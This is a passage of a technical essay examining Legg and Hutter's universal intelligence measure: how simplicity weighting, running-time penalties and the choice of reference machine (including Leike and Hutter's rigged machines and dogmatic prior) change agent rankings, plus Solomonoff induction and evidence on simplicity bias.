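K(n) grows slowly. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives an upper bound of log n + 2 log log n plus a constant, with logarithms to base 2. The combined weight of the n-bit group therefore falls no faster than 1/(n (log n)²), up to a constant factor. Between n = 100 and n = 1,000, the weight of a typical environment falls by a factor of more than 2⁹⁰⁰, while this lower bound for the whole group falls by a factor of about 22.

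Most of these environments also have no description much shorter than themselves. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* uses the standard counting argument to show that at least 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ + 1 strings of n bits have no description more than c bits shorter than themselves. For c = 10, that is over 99.9% of them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's figure of 95% seems to come from the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, which allows for only one environment at each length.

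If the groups from n = 2 upwards had weights exactly proportional to 1/(n (log n)²), about a tenth of the total weight would lie above 100 bits and about a thirtieth above a million bits. The true shares depend on the constants, which depend on the reference machine. Some machines would put almost all the weight below 100 bits, as Alexander says, but not all machines would. Some concentration is unavoidable, because any weighting of infinitely many environments with a finite total must put at least 99% of its weight on some finite set of them.

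A better version of the complaint concerns the differences between agents. Most strings of n bits are patternless, and no agent can predict them. Averaged over all strings of one length, every agent does equally well, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, so these environments have weight but hardly affect the ranking. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe other environments that are formally complex but simple in practice. One repeats the same 1,000 patternless rounds forever, and those rounds take many bits to specify. Another hides all its complexity behind a single sequence of n actions, which an agent acting at random would find once in 2ⁿ attempts. They conclude that most of the measure comes from extremely simple patterns. That seems right as a tendency, but it is unclear how much of the difference between two given agents comes from complex environments.

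The proposed remedies also require choices. Bill Hibbard suggested excluding all environments below some level of complexity, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe see no clear way to set the level, and weak agents would have no environments left in which they could succeed. Alexander drops numerical weights and treats environments as voters, each of which backs the agent that earns more in it. With infinitely many voters there is no ordinary majority, so the winner depends on an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of voters win. Logicians have proved that the kind Alexander prefers, in which no finite set can win, exists but that nobody can produce an example. Under such an ultrafilter, if each environment votes at most once, all the environments below 100 bits together make no difference to the result, the opposite extreme from weighting by simplicity. The choice of ultrafilter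 therefore replaces the choice of weights.

### Charging for running time

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long a program runs. An environment with a program of a few lines would count as simple even if the program needed longer than the age of the universe to compute the first reward. Leonid Levin's alternative, Kt, is the lowest possible sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time. Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to the sum as one extra bit of program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior also depends on both length and running time.

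Legg and Hutter suggest either of these as a replacement for K in a practical test, because both are computable. With Kt, once a program that produces the object is found to give a value of c, no program that runs for more than 2ᶜ steps can give a lower value, so the search can stop at that limit. They add that a short program with an enormous running time isn't what people normally mean by simple. An environment needs a slightly different rule because it goes on interacting without end, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count its slowest response within a fixed number of rounds as its running time.

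Including running time in the measure of complexity can reverse the weights. Suppose one environment has a 40-bit program that takes 2³⁰ steps to respond, and another has a 60-bit program that takes 32 steps. If only length counts, the slow environment weighs about a million times as much as the quick one. If the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps is added to the length, their complexities are 70 and 65, and the quick one weighs 32 times as much. Both rules are reasonable ways to measure simplicity, so someone who has decided to favour simple environments still has to choose between them.

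The penalty for complexity applies only to the environment. Legg and Hutter do not penalize agents for using a lot of computing power, because efficiency is not part of their definition. They say a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt in the 1990s to build the C-test, a set of letter series graded by complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. But fairly simple specialised programs later did reasonably well on some ordinary IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded from this that the C-test was not universal either.

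### A test that runs

Computing complexities is slow even when the measure includes running time. The C-test required running more than 2 trillion programs for a single 15-symbol program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid the calculation by drawing programs at random, bit by bit, and averaging an agent's rewards over the environments those programs produce. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a program, so shorter programs automatically get more weight. An environment's weight comes from all the programs that produce it, though the shortest contributes most.

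Their reference machine is BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions for moving along a tape, changing its cells, reading, writing and looping. They add a ninth that writes a random symbol. In each round the program reads the agent's action and writes one symbol for the reward, which they scale to between −100 and 100, and one for the observation. They throw out any program that exceeds 1,000 steps in a round. One bit at the start of each program determines whether all its rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

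Legg and Veness tested six agents. One acted at random, and another tracked the average reward for each action but ignored its observations. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. The last was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In runs of 100,000 rounds they finished in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first and the random agent last. In shorter runs MC-AIXI did worse relative to the other agents, apparently because its elaborate model of the world took longer to learn, while the others stayed in the same order. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score.

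Changing the number of symbols, or the order of reward and observation, did not qualitatively affect the results. Legg and Veness are encouraged that BF was the first reference machine they tried, though they call it only one data point. They also accept that no experiment can show a test of intelligence to be correct. The expected ranking came from what they already believed about the agents, and most of the six were refinements of simpler ones. If one agent does at least as well as another in almost every environment, almost any weighting will rank it higher, so the result is little evidence for weighting by simplicity in particular.

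The test offers some evidence on Alexander's complaint. Legg and Veness generated 200,000 usable programs, of which almost 40% had 10 symbols or fewer. The number of programs fell exponentially with length, faster than the theoretical total does, so the complaint applies better to the test than to the formula. Yet programs of 20 symbols or more still had a significant share of the weight. A symbol is worth a little over three bits, so Alexander's line of 100 bits is roughly 30 symbols. Legg and Veness looked at environments of that length and found many of them incomprehensible.

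## How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

Switching to another reference machine provably changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but this bound does very little to keep the ranking of agents from changing. Hibbard (2008) reports in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that Legg and Hutter thought the bound meant one could simply pick a reference machine for universal intelligence.

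### A constant in the exponent

Suppose U and V are two universal machines. Because U can run any program, someone can write an interpreter that makes U behave like V. Putting the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for an object x gives a program for x on U, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter in bits. The same c works for every x, and an interpreter in the other direction gives a similar limit. This is the invariance theorem.

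For compression, the constant hardly matters. If a file shrinks to a billion bits on one machine, a 1,000-bit interpreter adds one part in a million. The constant matters only slightly more for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that when Ray Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, the number of wrong guesses is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds only a constant to that limit. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), such results led theorists, as a working rule, to treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that are true on all machines. But Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, warns that artificial intelligence and physics often deal with short strings, for which a constant can be most of the total.

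In universal intelligence, however, complexity is an exponent. If every environment became ten bits longer, all scores would shrink by the same factor of 1,024 and the ranking would stay the same. But c is only a limit, and within it the lengths can change by different amounts, some up and some down. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.3 in a card game, while B earns 0.3 and 0.9. On one machine the maze takes 20 bits and the card game 23, so the maze counts eight times as much and A ranks higher. On another machine the maze takes 23 bits and the card game 20, so B ranks higher, even though each length has changed by only three bits.

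If the interpreters take c bits in one direction and d in the other, the theorem guarantees that A stays ahead of B only when A's score is more than 2^(c+d) times B's. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose weights that give a random agent a score of 1/2 on a scale that ends at 1. No agent can then score more than twice as much as the random one, so if c and d add up to even one bit, the theorem cannot guarantee that the best agent stays ahead of the random one. A very compact interpreter of 100 characters, at eight bits each, would take 800 bits.

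### One environment can decide everything

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a ranking stays the same when the reference machine changes, and Hibbard proved the stronger result that rankings can change as much as anyone likes. For any environment μ and any ε > 0, there is a universal machine on which every agent π scores at least V(π, μ)/2 but less than V(π, μ)/2 + ε, where V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ.

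On Hibbard's machine, the program consisting of a single 1 runs the environment μ. Programs that begin with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, do nothing. If a program begins with n + 1 zeros, the machine passes the rest to an ordinary universal machine. μ therefore has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2. The machine can still run all the other environments, but their programs are so long that their combined weight is less than 2^-n, which is less than a millionth when n = 20.

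Halving every agent's score doesn't change their order, so the ranking under this machine depends only on how well agents do in μ, except where their results in μ nearly tie. If μ is chess against a strong opponent, Deep Blue moves from near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's ranking to near the top.

The chosen environment can also contain a whole examination, drawing a task from a list with fixed probabilities and then setting the agent that task. The agent's expected reward is then its weighted average over the list. A simplicity weighting can therefore match a nursing school's entrance test to within a millionth, or a company's list of chores weighted by the wages that automating each would save. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives the general result that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a computable weight function. Proposing to weight environments by simplicity therefore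 excludes almost nothing until the machine is specified, since nearly any task can count as simple on the right machine.

In the first section, A and B dominated C, which put them above C under every weighting. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another when the measure includes all computable environments. Suppose two agents make no random choices and, after some shared history, act differently while there is still reward to earn. One environment replays that history, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as the first agent does and nothing to any other. A second environment does the same for the second agent. Neither agent dominates, so by Hibbard's theorem each outranks the other on some universal machine.

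### Heaven, hell and AIXI

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is guaranteed the top score only if it and the measure use the same reference machine. Hibbard pointed out that another agent could outscore AIXI if the machines differed. Leike and Hutter later worked out how low AIXI's score could go.

They use the fact that mixing any extra environment into a simplicity weighting, in any proportion, produces a weighting that belongs to another universal machine. In their simplest example, the extra environment offers two actions at the start. One leads to heaven, a reward of 1 forever, and the other to hell, a reward of 0 forever. They give this environment a weight of 0.999 and leave 0.001 for the original weighting. An agent whose first action leads to heaven then scores above 0.999, and one whose first action leads to hell scores below 0.001, regardless of what else either can do.

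Leike and Hutter's Corollary 14 shows that a reference machine can be chosen so that AIXI scores no more than ε, while any agent that begins with a different action scores at least 1 − ε. Choosing it requires knowing only AIXI's first action. The machine then gives most of the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever.

The other two corollaries depend on what Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior. A prior is the set of weights that an agent like AIXI starts with as its beliefs. The dogmatic prior can be built around any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. It adds an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent keeps to that policy, but sends the agent to hell the first time it departs from it. If ε is 0.001, Leike and Hutter's weights give this environment about 99.9% of AIXI's initial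 belief. That share can't fall while AIXI obeys, because an obedient agent sees the same things in either case. The expected reward from disobeying is then less than 0.001, so AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.001 from obeying.

Leike and Hutter apply this to a game of predicting bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If the imposed policy gets one bit in three right, AIXI keeps getting one in three right, although tossing a coin would get half. AIXI avoids this only if it gives no weight to rewards after the next one, because threats about the future then can't affect its choices.

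Corollary 13 follows from choosing a policy that scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior imitates that policy, so it also scores close to the minimum. Corollary 15 is about scores on the rigged machine itself, where the imposed policy comes within ε of the maximum. There is therefore a universal machine on which an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

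A bad choice of machine causes a predictor to make only a limited number of mistakes, but it can permanently disable an agent. This is because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it soon sees evidence against a wrong belief, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns the value of its own policy correctly, but it may not learn the value of actions it never tries.

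More exploration would help. Leike and Hutter cite BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average shortfall from the best possible result tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. They doubt that this is a good standard of intelligence. BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap, because once it is trapped, even the best action is little better than any other. The standard also wouldn't rank agents, since it only separates those that eventually do well from those that don't.

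### Small machines and short interpreters

These constructions look like cheating, and Leike and Hutter themselves say that people should regard the machines as unnatural. But it is hard to state a criterion of naturalness that excludes these machines and leaves only one, or at least a group of machines that all produce the same ranking.

Legg and Hutter considered limiting the complexity of the reference machine itself. This would exclude some bad machines, such as one Müller describes that prints a particular string of a million coin tosses when its program is 0 and otherwise behaves normally. That machine can't be small, because its design has to contain the string. But the heaven-or-hell environment can be described in a sentence, so building it into a machine adds very little complexity. Measuring a machine's complexity also requires a notation for machines, and a design that is short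 in one notation may be long in another.

Hutter had earlier suggested a different test, requiring a machine to have a short interpreter on some trusted reference machine. One could also require the trusted machine to have a short interpreter on the machine being tested. Leike and Hutter calculated how long the interpreters would be for their rigged machines under both tests.

| Rigged machine | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on it | Extra bits to run it on the ordinary machine |
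|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic, with margin ε | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | Enough to describe the policy, ε and the ordinary machine |
| Indifferent, for m rounds | m | Enough to describe m and the ordinary machine |

The indifferent machine gives all agents the same score over their first m rounds. Each of its programs starts with m arbitrary bits, and each 1 makes the machine reverse the agent's action in the corresponding round. Averaged over all settings of those bits, the agent's actions make no difference. To cover a lifetime of 1,000 rounds, m must be 1,000, so running the ordinary machine on this one takes 1,000 extra bits. Requiring interpreters to be short would therefore exclude it.

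The dogmatic machine needs far fewer bits. A margin of 0.001 takes ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a margin of a millionth takes 20. In the other direction, the number of bits depends mainly on how complicated the policy is, and doing nothing is about as simple as a policy can be, so both interpreters can be short. A limit below ten bits would keep this machine out, but it would probably also exclude almost every pair of programming languages in use.

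Even a limit that worked would only compare machines with a trusted one, and somebody would still have to choose the trusted one. Leike and Hutter make this objection themselves.

### Weighting the machines

Müller tried to avoid relying on any particular machine by weighting each one by how easily the others emulate it. In the coin-toss example, the bad machine can emulate the good one by reading a single extra bit, a 1, at the start of each program. The good machine needs to be given the string, about a million bits, to emulate the bad one. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general the ones that are hard to emulate.

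Müller makes this precise with a random walk. A universal machine reads a random bit and then treats all further input as some other machine would. In effect it has become that other machine, which reads the next random bit, and so on. The walk skips any machine that is not universal. It should often reach machines that are easy to emulate and rarely reach the others. If the share of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that share would be a weight that nobody had chosen, and averaging complexity over the machines with these weights would give a measure that does not depend on any particular machine.

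Müller proved that the shares do not settle down. There is an infinite series of universal machines in which the first turns into the second with probability 1/2, the second into the third with probability 3/4, the third into the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts on the series has at least that chance of following it forever. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

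The walk does settle down on some restricted sets of machines. In one of Müller's examples, a certain string of bits resets every machine in the set to the same starting machine. The resulting weights are well defined, but they depend on the string and on the starting machine. Müller also shows that such a set is never the only candidate. Relabelling all the outputs, for example so that each machine prints a different string wherever it used to print 10111, gives another set on which the walk also settles down. Each new label then has the probability of the label it replaced.

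Müller thinks relabelling will make every other attempt fail too. Suppose physicists want to measure the complexity of the state of a gas. They could list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, in various data formats, and a computer could translate between any two of these encodings. The complexity depends on the encoding, and nothing in the mathematics of computation makes one encoding the correct one. The two observers in an earlier section, one of whom had swapped 0 and 1, had the same problem.

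Müller proves the result for the random walk but only argues for the wider claim. The argument is a good one against any method that treats all encodings alike, since such a method provides no basis for preferring one. It doesn't rule out methods that treat encodings differently, for instance by using physics to select the machine.

Averaging over the machines without a random walk does not help either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, considers a predictor that mixes the priors of all universal machines, giving each some weight. Young proves that every such mixture is identical to the prior of a single universal machine, and that every universal machine's prior is also such a mixture. Choosing weights therefore offers the same range of priors as choosing one machine. Young points out that if some machines really are better for learning, the weights can't be arbitrary,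 and someone has to justify them.

Researchers can often proceed without settling which reference machine is the right one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that universal machines are not unique and fixes one as the reference for the rest of the paper. This openly stated convention is harmless for theorems that are true on every machine, but a ranking of agents can change with the machine chosen.

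### Weak constraints in place of short programs

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett blames the ranking's dependence on the reference machine on measuring simplicity by program length. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so a claim about how well a program performs is incomplete unless it also specifies the hardware. Bennett compares treating the two separately to Descartes' separation of mind and body. He proposes judging a rule by what it permits rather than by its length. Among the rules that fit everything seen so far, a learner should prefer the weakest, meaning the least specific. The rules of chess, for example, are weaker than a record of one game because they apply to every game.

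In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) starts with a finite vocabulary of facts that a given piece of hardware can register. A statement is a set of those facts that can be true together, and its weakness is the number of possible statements that contain it. Bennett argues that weaker rules are more likely to carry over from the examples to the wider task. Suppose ten decisions lie outside what a learner has seen, and one rule permits seven of them while another permits four. Bennett's formula gives the first rule a chance of carrying over of 2⁷/2¹⁰, or 1/8, and the second 2⁴/2¹⁰, or 1/64. Unlike K, weakness is computable, because the vocabulary is finite. The definition also uses no reference machine.

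But the choice of vocabulary can also change the ranking, much as the choice of reference machine does. Suppose the vocabulary contains the facts that a lamp is on and that the lamp is off, two independent facts that are possible only when the lamp is on, and one that is possible only when it is off. Four statements then contain "the lamp is on" and two contain "the lamp is off", so "the lamp is on" is weaker. If we add two more independent facts that are possible only when the lamp is off, eight statements contain "the lamp is off" and it becomes the weaker one, although nothing about the lamp has changed.

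Bennett also assumes that all tasks expressible in the vocabulary are equally likely. The 2023 paper argues that any other distribution would mean the environment favored some goals over others. But as with the grouped functions, the result depends on what counts as one task, which the vocabulary determines.

So we now have to choose a vocabulary instead of a programming language. This may still be an improvement. A single robot's sensors and circuits determine what it can register, which leaves little choice of vocabulary, and Bennett's claim about the upper limit of intelligent behaviour applies explicitly to a fixed vocabulary. But a measure of intelligence has to compare robots with different circuits, which requires a common vocabulary that their hardware doesn't supply.

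### Whether ordinary machines agree

A defender of universal intelligence could accept these results and reply that nobody proposes to use a rigged machine. Programmers can recognise an ordinary language even if they can't define one. If capable agents rank in the same order on all ordinary machines, the lack of a definition would do little harm, just as most early thermometers ranked bodies in the same order before anyone could say what temperature was. Legg and Hutter expected something like this, and Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic.

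None of the theorems above refutes this defence, because they are about what some reference machine can do, and ordinary machines might all behave well. The defence is a claim about particular languages and agents, so only experiments can test it. In Legg and Veness's experiment, which used only one language, BF, the six agents finished in the expected order.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) compares several unusual reference machines. They are language models, and their programs are hints in plain English. An examinee sees the start of a sequence, such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N (the first letters of the chemical elements, in order), and has to continue it. The item's difficulty is the smallest number of bits needed to encode a hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model needs to do so. A hint takes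 fewer bits the more probable it is under the reference model, and "chemical elements" would take few.

Hernández-Orallo used three reference models: Qwen3-14B, its smaller relative Qwen3-8B, and Phi-4-reasoning, from a different developer. Each determined the difficulty of the 32 to 51 items it could handle, and twelve other models took the test. An examinee's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The three reference models ranked the twelve examinees almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement). Abilities came out about 1.46 times as high with Qwen3-8B as with Qwen3-14B because the weaker model needs longer hints, but that is a change of unit.

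This is encouraging for the defence, but there are reasons not to lean on it heavily. The examinees ranged from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which solved under 9% of one set of items, to GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 59%. Almost any sensible test would put those two in the right order. Closely matched models are a harder case, and there the reference model sometimes did matter. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash fell to one third at a difficulty of 171 bits and that of Claude Fable 5.1 at 165. With Phi-4-reasoning, the order was reversed, at 162 bits for Gemini and 174 for Claude. (Another model answered some of the questions that Claude refused, and the two reference models certified different items, so the reversal may not be entirely due to the change of machine.)

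All three reference models learned largely from human writing. Hernández-Orallo chose language models to tie the measure to human culture, and acknowledges that the items are in English and lean towards Western culture. The models' agreement may therefore reflect what is simple for people who write in English. The test also differs from universal intelligence in that the reference model determines an item's difficulty, not its weight.

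Hernández-Orallo found that two language models had a mild version of the advantage AIXI has on its own machine. On 28 sequences that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning could handle, each model's failures matched its own measure of difficulty better than the other's, clearly for Qwen3-14B and only slightly for Phi-4-reasoning. The two measures matched the failures of the other twelve models about equally well. Hernández-Orallo therefore advises against scoring a reference model on a test that it was used to build.

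Researchers could use Legg and Veness's method to test the defence more directly. They could draw environments at random from several unrelated programming languages, run the same closely matched agents in all of them, and check whether their ranking stays the same.

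## Whether simplicity has authority as a weighting

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, or experiments showed that all ordinary machines rank agents alike, one could still ask why success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complex one. Legg and Hutter took Occam's razor as given. Others have defended it by arguing that a rational agent should expect its environment to be simple, that real environments mostly are simple, or that some ways of describing the world fit its structure better than others. These arguments all concern what to believe, but a measure of intelligence also needs a reason to weight environments by those beliefs.

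### What a rational agent should expect

Legg and Hutter discuss a familiar test question that asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone says 10, because the kth number seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. It equals 2k plus 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4), and the added part is zero for the first four numbers. Changing the 2 in front of the brackets can produce any fifth number. The first four numbers are therefore no evidence for 10 over any other number, and Legg and Hutter think people choose it because they prefer the simpler rule, perhaps without noticing.

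Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a method of prediction and in 1978 proved a limit on its errors. As Sterkenburg (2016) explains in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, the method gives each sequence the probability that a universal machine fed with random bits will produce output that starts with that sequence. This probability is higher if short programs can produce the sequence. To predict the next bit, the method compares the probability of the sequence so far followed by a 0 with that of the sequence followed by a 1.

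This is equivalent to mixing the predictions of every computable source of data, each with its own weight. Suppose the data are the binary digits of π, and the source that produces them has a weight of 2^-100. The mixture then gives the first n digits a probability of at least 2^-100, however large n is. That probability is the product of the probabilities the mixture gave to each correct digit. Whenever the mixture gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times. If a source of the same weight involves chance, the theorem limits the total expected error to 100 bits (the negative logarithm of the weight), and the predictions converge on the true probabilities.

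Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) write in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that, thanks to Solomonoff, one can argue that the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference is solved. They also think Solomonoff's method does justice to both Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and William of Occam's advice to keep only the simplest.

Sterkenburg objects that the proof does not depend on simplicity. The same limit holds for any countable list of hypotheses with any positive weights. Suppose someone gives a weight of 1/2 to a sequence that begins with the results of a million coin tosses, and a weight of 2^-1000 to the sequence that is all zeros. This person strongly prefers a complex hypothesis to one of the simplest possible. But if the data are all zeros, the resulting method gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000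 times. The proof requires the true source to be on the list. Solomonoff's list contains the computable sources, so Sterkenburg concludes that methods which assume computability are reliable if that assumption is true, and that this does not justify Occam's razor.

A defender could reply that the weights on an infinite list have to shrink eventually, and that 2^-K shrinks about as slowly as any computable weighting can. For any rival weighting, the error limits can be better than those of 2^-K by at most a fixed number of bits. This is a real advantage, but 2^-K has it whichever universal machine is used to define K, including the rigged ones. The advantage is also compatible with any order of preference among the first billion environments. In a later chapter, *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg attributes the method's reliability to its giving some weight to every hypothesis in its class,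 and finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds.

Another problem for universal intelligence is that the theorem relies on a predictor revising its weights. As data arrive, the starting weights matter less and less, so nearly any will do in the long run. Universal intelligence never revises its weights, so the theorem is a poor reason to fix one set of them permanently.

Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two standard defences of the method conflict. When critics object that its predictions depend on the reference machine, defenders answer that the predictions from different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. Critics also object that the predictions cannot be computed, and defenders answer that computers can approximate them, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time.

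But the approximations need not converge. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any computable predictor gives zero probability to some computable sequence, such as one that always does the opposite of what the predictor expects. Two approximations can rule out different sequences. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one predictor allows something that another rules out, it must give some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement, even though they see the same evidence. Long-run agreement can therefore be guaranteed only by methods that no machine can use.

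Neth considers the reply that an agent could hold the ideal beliefs and use the approximation only to calculate, but doubts that a physical agent could hold beliefs that no computer can represent. *Solomonoff induction* adds that all computable predictors count as approximations to the ideal, given a suitable machine and suitable limits, so the advice to approximate it rules out none of them. People can still measure agents with 2^-K, since those agents need not be able to compute it, but these objections undermine the claim that a rational machine would have to share those weights.

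### Whether the world favours simplicity

Perhaps simple environments are more common. In the 1970s Leonid Levin proved that a random program produces a given output with probability 2^-K, up to a constant factor, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Few natural processes resemble a random program on a universal machine, but Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result that covers many of them. They consider any fixed procedure, or map, that turns inputs into outputs, as chemistry turns an RNA sequence into a folded shape. Suppose that random inputs produce one output one time in 1,024. Someone who knows the map can list all the outputs with their probabilities and give this one a code of about 11 bits. If the map is also short to describe, the output has a short description,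 so the common outputs of such a map must be simple.

Dingle and colleagues express this as an upper limit on an output's probability, 2^(−aC − b), where C is an estimate of the output's complexity from a standard compression method, and a and b depend on the map. They tested it on several computer models. In one, they folded 20,000 random RNA sequences, each 55 units long. Fewer than 0.1% of the roughly 10 trillion possible shapes account for half of all sequences. In a model of a biological clock with 15 adjustable parameters, they tried a million random settings and recorded each result as a series of 50 rises and falls. About 2% of the results accounted for half the settings. In both models the common outputs were simple, and the limit fitted well.

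Dingle and colleagues also built a map without this bias. It used a 32-by-32 table of random 1s and −1s to turn one string of 32 bits into another. Some outputs were again far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler. Such a table takes about 1,000 bits to specify, so the map was not simple. When they instead made tables by shifting a single row one place at a time, common outputs were simple only if that row was simple.

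So simple laws tend to produce simple results, but we can't infer from this that the laws are simple. Dingle and colleagues leave open how many of the patterns scientists study come from simple maps. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists protein structures, neural networks and several other systems in which researchers have since found this bias toward simplicity. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* says it "has yet to be determined" which systems will show the bias.

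The results also give little support to universal intelligence's rule of halving an environment's weight for each extra bit of K. The constant a was 0.32 for RNA, 0.60 for a model of financial trading and 0.13 for a model of plant growth. At 0.32, adding 20 to an output's estimated complexity lowers the limit by a factor of about 84, whereas adding 20 bits to K lowers an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. The compression method doesn't measure complexity in the same units as K, so these figures don't refute the halving rule either. The formula gives only an upper limit, so some simple outputs may also be rare.

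*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures how far data labels can be compressed in tasks that people set for machines. A trained neural network can compress the labels in a data set because those it predicts confidently take very few bits to record. If the labels had no pattern, the network and the remaining bits would together take up at least as much space as a plain list of the labels. For most of the tables of data tested, and for two standard collections of labelled photographs, the two together took up much less. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the uniform distribution in the no-free-lunch theorems is completely unlike the real world.

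They found that the networks were also biased towards simplicity. They turned tables, including one of airline delays, into images with one pixel for each feature, and a network designed for photographs still learned to predict the labels well. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and the bias towards simple sequences was stronger in its largest version than in its smallest. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random settings produced simple strings made from two symbols far more often than coin tosses would.

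This is good evidence that the tasks people give to neural networks have patterns that very different networks can find. It is weaker evidence about the world in general, because people rarely collect and label data unless they expect a pattern. Compressible labels also rule out equal weighting, but they don't favour any particular alternative.

In a follow-up experiment, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*) varied the strength of neural networks' bias toward simple functions. Each target function gave a yes or no answer for each of 128 inputs. The networks were trained on the answers for 64 inputs and tested on the rest. Starting a network with more widely scattered random settings weakened its bias, and these networks did significantly worse when the target was simple. Networks with the stronger bias and those with the weaker bias both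 did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fitted the data did no better than chance on any target.

The weakened preference still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the complex ones were still more probable in total. In the more successful network, the probability of each function fell almost exactly as fast as the number of functions grew. This is the closest there is to experimental support for halving the weight with every bit, although the complexity is again an estimate from compression. *Solomonoff induction* warns against treating such a network's preferences as a universal preference for simplicity, since they match one particular kind of compression.

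The experiment explains why a preference for simplicity helps when the targets are simple. Whether simple targets deserve more weight is a separate question, and the answer may depend on the problem. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should distrust simple solutions to hard problems, which nature took millions of years to solve. A simple rule that seems to work on such a problem probably relies on a superficial feature of the training examples.

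Even if simple tasks deserve more weight, weighting them more heavily may not help learning much. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2014), Tom Everitt, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved that search programs no longer perform equally well on average when simpler problems get more weight, and set upper and lower bounds on the resulting advantage.

A simple case shows why a simplicity weighting gives search programs only limited help. Consider the N functions that have a height of 1 at one of N points and 0 everywhere else. Given N, each can be specified by the position of its peak, which takes about log₂ N bits, plus a fixed number of bits, c, for the rest. Each function therefore has a weight of at least about 2^-c/N, and together they have at least about 2^-c, however large N is. Finding a zero rules out only that point, so any search program has to check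 about half the points on average. The average search time under the simplicity weighting is therefore at least about 2^-c × N/2, a lower bound that doubles when the number of points doubles.

### Green, grue and natural properties

The arguments so far assume that we can tell which hypotheses are simple. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made this look much harder by inventing the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has yet. Every emerald anyone has observed is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, the next one will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

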